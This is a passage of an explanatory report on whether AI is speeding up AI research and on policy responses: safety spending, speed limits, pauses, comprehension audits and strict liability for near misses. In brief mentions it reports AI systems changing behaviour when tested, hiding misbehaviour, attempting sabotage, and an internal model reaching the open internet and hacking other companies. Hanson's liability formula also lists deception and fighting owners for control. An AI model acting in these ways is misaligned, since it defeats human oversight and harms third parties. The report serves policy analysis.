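The post's author guesses that the second measure was only about 1.55 at the time. METR (2026) found a similar gap between speed and value in a survey of technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI let them produce 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times as much in March 2027. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

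Code output gives a higher figure than Redwood Research's guess. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard formula in an analysis METR (2026) published converts this to a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8-fold. The analysis assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but it may be worth less. The Decoder reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

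If people really worked four times as fast, research effort would rise less than fourfold, because the compute for experiments would stay the same. In Redwood Research's formula, labour has a weight of 0.55, so research effort would rise by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Applying the same weight to the other estimates puts all of them further below the threshold.

| Speed-up of people's work over 16 points | Increase in research effort | Gain per ECI point | Further gain from each 1% |
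|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, with no adjustment for compute | 4-fold | 9% | 0.56% |
| Fourfold | 2.15-fold | 5% | 0.31% |
| 2.8-fold, from code output | 1.8-fold | 3.6% | 0.23% |
| 1.55-fold, Redwood Research's guess | 1.3-fold | 1.5% | 0.10% |

The last column would have to reach 1% for the loop to sustain itself. All the figures are rough. For example, the staff survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model at the end of the 16 points.

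### What could change the answer

An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 2% and each of the last eight by 17%, the total would still be about fourfold, but the loop would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain per point could also fall again, because AI agents that optimise algorithms on their own often make quick progress and then run out of easy improvements.

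The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the unadjusted fourfold speed-up exceeds it. At 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for the initial training of the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18% per point. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how much compute they have used to train models since 2024.

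The largest gap is in data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. With this data, researchers could estimate e without relying on self-reported productivity. Using earlier work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one ECI point has about the same effect as adding 15% to 30% more AI workers of the same quality. If a company spends its budget efficiently, its gain from more AI workers is proportional to their share of the budget. If running AI took 10% of the research budget, one point would therefore raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For one point to raise it by 15%, running AI would have to take up half of the budget at the higher estimate and all of it at the lower one.

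OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but this does not fill this gap. The share could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and only the second would put OpenAI near the threshold. The rise shows that OpenAI expects more from its coding agents than before, but it does not measure how much research they produce.

A company would get the most informative evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers, more compute or a better model, but this experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

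### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Sarma and colleagues want governments to reconsider their plans when AI automates more than half of AI research, which is about twice the share Claude led in August.

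The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain would be larger if AI also sped up the work that people lead, and smaller if Claude mostly led work that nobody would otherwise have done.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures together, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of people. If AI is replacing researchers, spending should shift towards compute, and the remaining staff should spend their time on different tasks.

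Judgement could remain a bottleneck after AI has taken over most of the coding. To measure it, Anthropic compared the choices that Claude and human researchers made at decision points in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is evidence that the bottleneck is easing, though choosing a good next step is easier than planning a whole research programme.

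Public benchmarks are becoming less useful for measuring whether AI progress is speeding up, because a test cannot show this once models solve nearly all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

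### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

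METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that guess is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research's formula, which attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, converts this back into a nearly fourfold speed-up of people's work. The staff survey's estimate may therefore have been too high in April and about right by October.

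Anthropic had expected AI's help to matter much less. In April, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed, which would mean about 40-fold. Redwood Research put the required gain at about fivefold, and reported that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about eightfold. METR's result is much easier to reconcile with the two lower figures.

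This is still not evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold. A nearly fourfold speed-up roughly matches the second row of the table, an average gain of about 5% per point, though the latest points may have added more. Anthropic also kept adding chips and staff during the period, whereas self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without such additions.

The shape of the trend would be more informative. An ECI score rises by a roughly constant amount each time training compute or algorithmic efficiency doubles. A steeper straight line therefore means faster exponential growth, while explosive growth would bend the line upwards. Epoch AI tests for both by fitting straight lines, lines with one break and several kinds of curve. METR's headline figure only compares the periods before and after October 2025, so it cannot distinguish a single break from a line that keeps bending.

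The size of the acceleration is also in doubt. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. With 1.4 and the same guess that AI caused 80% of the change, Redwood Research's formula gives only a twofold speed-up of people's work. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the link between these scores and broader abilities is uncertain.

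Outsiders cannot check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, a finding that Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This finding is very important for the economic models, but it is among the hardest to verify. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that it soon might.

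Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it doesn't depend on benchmarks. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI published its own. Loss fell over time at both companies. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a company could speed up greatly at that stage without changing the trend.

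### A warning threshold with a different meaning

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. This threshold concerns the speed of progress, while Cunningham and colleagues' condition concerns whether progress would keep accelerating with fixed inputs, so a company could meet either one without meeting the other.

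In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor did exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, concludes from it that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

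An uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to tell whether a company is above or below two. The dispute over 1.97 is more useful as evidence of how much the public account of a borderline result depends on the company writing it.

### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study that asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%.

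If the relationship between the ECI and compute has held, scores rising 1.9 times as fast mean that effective compute is growing about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic would then have gone almost halfway from the old growth rate to triple that rate in about a year, with three years left. This makes 8% look low, although one company's benchmark scores don't measure the whole industry.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. Even with such a system, progress would slow down if r were below one.

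Redwood Research's post explained in advance how evidence of a large speed-up would change its forecast. Its median estimate was that AI would match people at AI research in about five years. If the fourfold speed-up turned out to be real, that estimate would fall to about two and a half years, mainly because AI would be closer to that ability than the post had assumed. METR's assessment provides some evidence that the speed-up is real.

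Political obstacles could push back all of these dates. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In the fastest case Cotra considers, the acceleration compounds, and a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year. This would require each increase in speed to produce another at least as large. METR observed one increase, which is consistent with both a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger and one that settles at about twice the old pace.

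## How much to spend on safety and how fast to proceed

Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety, and how fast to let companies proceed, before anyone knows whether the acceleration that METR measured will continue. If the decision were left to the companies, they would probably spend too little on safety and move too fast, because a developer keeps much of the gain from being first and bears very little of the harm from a catastrophe.

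Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. American agencies value each death they prevent at about $10 million, so the risk costs the average American $100,000, or about $34 trillion in total. The shareholders of a $1 trillion company can lose at most the company's value, so the risk costs them only $10 billion, not counting their own lives. If six months of testing would halve the risk, the tests would be worth $17 trillion to the country but $5 billion to the company. The company will skip them if it would lose more than $5 billion in profits to a rival by waiting, even though society loses little when customers buy a similar product from the rival. Liability could shift more of the cost onto the company, but only as much as it can pay.

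Companies also capture only part of AI's benefits, which by itself would make them invest too little. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, still considers the outcome without government intervention almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy transformative AI.

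### Growth against existential risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when faster growth is worth a risk of human extinction. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of ending the world. (Jones made up the 1% for illustration.) Society should keep using the AI as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

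where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The risk therefore costs 6% of consumption a year at first, less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and society should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

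How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the start, and society should not use the AI at all.

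The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment of adoption. It also allows AI to lengthen life, by halving the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction that society should accept:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
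|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even a singularity is worth little more than 10% growth, because well-being has a ceiling. When γ is 2, the average American today scores 6 on a well-being scale that ends at 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the highest justifiable risk falls to about 7%.

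Longer lives make a much bigger difference, since a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI. This benefit does not shrink as people get richer. Giving more weight to future generations can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

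The 91% is a good reason not to base policy on the model. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones accepts that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner add that γ describes how people trade consumption in one year against consumption in another, and may be a poor measure of humanity's willingness to risk extinction. The model also considers only AI now or no AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets society pause to work on safety and lets the economy grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. If ten years of research could cut the risk from 20% to 5%, AI now should be compared with safer AI ten years later.

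### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts consider AI at least as dangerous. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid-19. Jones and two colleagues had earlier used a model to estimate that avoiding the pandemic's deaths would have been worth 28% of GDP.

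The value agencies place on a life leads to a similar conclusion. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only a small part of it.

In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over the next ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This result depends heavily on how well the spending works.

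| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

When spending is more effective, the recommended amount can be lower. In the last row it is below the baseline because less money is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The recommended amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

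These recommendations look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula in the March 2025 version appears to weigh the benefit against one year's spending instead of ten. Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so optimal spending in the model becomes zero if the risk is 1% or 2%, 8.3% of GDP if it is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Spending on this scale would therefore make sense at the risk levels the surveyed researchers gave, if all of that risk fell within the next decade, but not at Jones's more cautious 1%. In the published version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

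Smaller programmes are easier to defend. Counting only people alive today, lowering the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in total. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of distant generations. They consider this a better basis for democratic policy, because an argument based on the far future would also imply that people now should make extreme sacrifices.

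The hardest number to estimate is how much risk a given programme would remove. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because AI systems may hide their misbehaviour. A government could spend billions and not know whether the risk had fallen. It therefore makes sense to start with programmes that can show results and to increase spending as evidence comes in. But the uncertainty is a weak reason to spend nothing, because even a tiny reduction in risk is very valuable.

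### Adopting a technology while learning its dangers

Slower adoption also lets people discover a technology's dangers while few depend on it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). According to Jones, they show that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible.

For example, suppose a technology would add 5% of GDP a year if the whole economy used it, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would show up within two years and do damage worth two years' GDP. Adopting it everywhere for two years would bring benefits worth 10% of a year's GDP and an expected loss of 20%, for an expected net loss of 10%. Trying it in a tenth of the economy would bring benefits of 1% and an expected loss of 2%, for an expected net loss of 1%, and people would still know after two years whether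 to continue. If they could repair three-quarters of the damage, immediate adoption everywhere would be better, with an expected net gain of 5%, compared with 0.5% from the trial.

A trial helps only if the danger appears on a small scale. Some AI systems can already recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a dangerous system might pass the trial. Other dangers may appear only once a system is widely used or in charge of important work.

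Delaying AI would mean losing lives as well as income. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, an extra 0.5% of the population would die for each year of delay. For people alive today, a one-year delay would then make sense only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The threshold is probably lower, because better medicine would mostly save old people, while extinction would also take the remaining decades of everyone younger. Slow growth could also prolong the danger. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may now be advanced enough to face large risks but too poor to spend enough on reducing them. If so, getting through this period quickly might be safer.

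Rivals may also keep developing AI during a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and methods. A longer pause would require an international agreement. But chips would accumulate while countries held back, so a takeoff could be very fast if the agreement collapsed.

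### Reporting and audits

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI development. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call "pace" vague because it could cover anything from reporting duties to a complete halt.

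Reporting is the least restrictive option. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, including how many times AI systems have tried to sabotage research, what they may do without human approval, and what share of sabotage attempts a company's monitoring catches in a test. Companies would confidentially give governments the most sensitive figures, such as how they divide their computing power and how much AI influences major decisions. If AI took part in more major decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

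Reporting alone doesn't trigger any action. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe that Anthropic and OpenAI publish several measures of automation, but that neither has proposed a level at which these would lead to limits. Any specific threshold may also miss the real danger. One AI researcher said in a survey cited in the paper, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

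Bodkin and colleagues would instead test whether people still understand the research. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work and question the staff responsible for it, who would have to answer without using AI. If nobody could explain a key part, work on it would stop until someone could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release its work. AI research could then go only as fast as people could learn what the AI had done.

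If one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, a trial of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The trial would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff about 150. Nobody has yet tried such audits at a leading AI company, and the few qualified auditors would depend on the same few companies for work. The audits also wouldn't require staff to explain a model's inner workings, which nobody fully understands, so staff could pass and still build a dangerous model.

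### Speed limits

A speed limit would restrict progress directly. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month, but does not develop the idea. A regulator could measure capability with an index like the ECI, using some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. AI Futures Project suggests using such measurements to adjust how much computing power companies may devote to research. If scores rose too fast, companies would have to shift some of their computing power from research to other uses.

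Monthly scores are probably too imprecise for this, since METR could not measure Anthropic's acceleration precisely even with about a year of data. A company could also train its models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch such training by training the models further on the same tasks and searching the company's research records.

Research inputs are easier to measure. AI Futures Project proposes that, once AI can do all software engineering, companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish almost all of the safety research, including its code. A regulator would then not have to decide which research was really about safety, because any company that used the safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its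 competitors.

Capabilities would still advance somewhat. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance them as much as another 5% of computing power would, and people would keep finding more efficient algorithms. Devoting a fixed share of computing power to safety would also slow progress mostly early in a takeoff. Extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks would be greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

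Another proposal would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time, so a feedback loop that relied on AI researchers could not produce a singularity. The rule would have little effect unless progress was fast. If capability doubled every six months, a nine-month-old model would be about a third as capable as the newest one. If it doubled every month, the older model would be less than one five-hundredth as capable. People who doubt a fast takeoff is possible would therefore give up little by agreeing to it. Enforcing the rule would be harder, because auditors would have to decide when ordinary programming or safety work counted as AI research.

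### Pauses and limits on risk

A pause would begin when AI reaches a chosen level of capability. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin around the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI. In the simplest version of a pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so they could not train new models.

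A rule that pauses AI development once AI passes a threshold could easily take effect too late, since AI may already have passed a more dangerous threshold by the time people agree that it has passed this one. Companies could also collect training data and improve their algorithms during the pause, then make a large jump when it ended. Fist and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds in advance. People disagree about pauses partly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, but someone who expects AI never to reach a threshold loses nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

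A limit on risk would directly cap each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over the coming period. The government would set the maximum, and independent assessors with full access to each company would estimate its risk. In an example from AI Futures Project, the probability of AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under the limit. With three companies, that 40% works out at about 1% per company per month for 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

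Unlike a limit on computing power, this approach would reward companies for safer designs as well as for going slowly. But it depends on estimates that nobody could check against experience. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use higher ones to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project prefers this approach in principle but thinks it needs the most preparation.

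### What the rules require in late 2026

None of the main rules in force in December 2026 limits how fast a company may improve its AI. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving regulators the power to do so. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, though it is unclear which incidents qualify. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, from that month, the European Commission could also evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

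The Commission could use these powers to hold back a dangerous model, but the Act doesn't limit the speed of the research that produces it. The early stages of a software explosion could happen entirely inside a company, using its unreleased models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers internal testing.

The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. They face further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews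 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Missing the December deadline carries no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

These commitments concern the safety of models, not the pace of research. The auditors could still help measure acceleration if companies gave them the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. But much of the evidence might stay secret, as it did in that case.

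State laws go further in some respects. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Fist and colleagues point out that neither law requires disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of leading AI models.

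Of the proposals, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, deals most directly with acceleration. It would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The reporting duty would give the government early warning but would not itself slow the research. Companies largely set their own pace for now, though OpenAI has said that democratic processes, not any one lab, should determine the pace of AI.

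### Spending on resilience instead

Governments could also prepare society for more powerful AI without slowing AI development. Fist and colleagues recommend investing in defences against cyberattacks and disease, partly because these would be useful even if AI research never accelerated. Hospitals, for example, already face hackers and epidemics. Such defences also help even if rivals refuse to slow down, since a bank that has fixed security flaws in its software is safer from attacks by any country's AI.

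It also fits Jones's account of weak links, because strengthening one essential system may do more good than spreading the same money across the economy.

Cybersecurity is the most promising case, because developers can give a new model to defenders before releasing it. Defenders can then find and fix flaws before attackers have a similarly powerful tool. Fist and colleagues consider this much harder in biology, where the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched like software flaws. Better software protection would do little to stop a company from using a powerful AI to gain economic or political control.

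Fist and colleagues see resilience as only a partial alternative to limits on AI research. If automated research crossed a dangerous threshold, they would encourage companies to move staff and computing power out of that research and into safety, resilience and wider use of existing AI. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. They also ask Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main centre of AI expertise. In most scenarios, Jones recommends spending at least one per cent of American GDP, which is more than 3,000 times as much.

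Many defences take longer to build than a fast takeoff would allow. A company can install a software update within days, but replacing old hospital systems or building vaccine factories can take years. If AI capabilities doubled every month, they would double 24 times during a two-year programme that began when the danger became obvious. Governments that want to rely on resilience therefore have to pay for much of it before they know whether a fast takeoff will happen.

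## Making developers liable for near misses

A government that funds defences or sets a speed limit has to decide in advance which dangers matter most. If the law instead makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to find the cheapest ways to prevent it. But the worst disasters would leave nobody to sue, or no money to collect. Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore propose charging companies heavily for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

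### Negligence and strict liability

Most accident lawsuits are negligence claims, in which the victim has to prove a lack of reasonable care. Weil told the interviewer Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that this would be hard to prove against an AI company. The victim has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Courts also consider only how carefully an activity was carried out. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a victim could not win by arguing that a company should never have built its AI.

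Product liability has a similar problem, even though lawyers often call it strict. A victim who blames a product's design generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

True strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and risky even when people are careful. This gives companies a reason to take precautions that are not yet standard practice. Suppose a new way of monitoring AI costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, but no other company uses it. A company that skips it probably won't be found negligent. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm, so it can expect to save $4 million by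 adopting the monitoring.

American courts could already treat the development of unpredictable AI as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks they should, but doesn't expect them to treat any software that way unless someone persuades them the danger is real.

### Harms that nobody can collect

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. After human extinction there would be no victims left to bring a lawsuit, and after a social collapse there might be no court to enforce a judgment. A smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the company responsible. A company that cannot pay the damages it might owe is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. A company worth $100 billion loses the same $100 billion whether its AI does $200 billion or $20 trillion of damage, so liability gives it no reason to keep the damage to the lower figure. Weil's *Tort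 Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* treats this as the central problem, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would jointly cover any damages the responsible company could not pay. Riskier companies would pay more, with risk estimated from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. The scheme would let victims collect more and give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. It would not help after a catastrophe that destroyed the companies or the courts.

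Hanson and Weil instead rely on punitive damages, which courts add to compensation. Economists defend these as a correction for harm that escapes liability. If only one victim in ten sues, charging the company ten times that victim's loss makes it pay for all the harm. No one could sue after human extinction, so the company would have to pay for that risk in a near-miss case.

### Hanson's formula

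Hanson set out a formula for this in 2023, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for runaway self-improvement. Hanson worries less about it than many others do, but wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. Liability would be strict, since it is hard to judge what proper care would be, and companies would have to show that they could pay, for example through insurance. The damages would be

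D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount added to it, and F is a multiplier above one. N counts how many of eight warning features contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deliberately deceived people
- its owners were negligent in monitoring it
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
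- it stole property from people other than its owners

Suppose M is $10 million and an accident does $50 million of harm.

| Features that contributed (N) | Damages if F is 1.5 | Damages if F is 2 | Damages if F is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $135 million | $240 million | $540 million |
| 5 | $456 million | $1.92 billion | $14.58 billion |
| 8 | $1.54 billion | $15.36 billion | $394 billion |

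M makes a close call expensive even when it does little damage. With F at 2, an accident with five features and only $10,000 of harm would cost the developer about $320 million. Hanson hoped that people who disagree about the danger could accept the formula and argue only about M and F. In a 2024 note, Hanson added that most of the money should go to a wide group rather than to the victims, because some people might otherwise profit from being harmed. (Hanson wrote that victims should get little more than D, but D is the whole amount, so the note must mean H.)

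Weil sees two problems with the formula. Several of the features are matters of degree, and there is no obvious reason to weight all eight equally. With F at 2, a dispute over whether a system was "agentic" could decide whether the company owes $960 million (N = 4) or $1.92 billion (N = 5). The fifth feature also brings back the question of whether the company took enough care, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

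The proposal assumes that near misses are more common than catastrophes. Hanson argues that a foom catastrophe needs many things to go wrong together, so cases in which one of them doesn't should be much more common. Suppose a catastrophe needs all eight features, and each occurs independently in half of all serious accidents. One accident in 256 then has all eight, while eight in 256 have exactly seven. If each feature occurs in 90% of accidents, however, 43% have all eight and only 38% have exactly seven. The features may also be correlated, since an AI that deceives its owners is probably more likely to fight them for control. Near misses could therefore become rarer relative to catastrophes as AI becomes more dangerous.

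The proposal also assumes that near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. If they do, a company that tries to avoid near misses will also prevent some catastrophes.

### Weil's punitive damages

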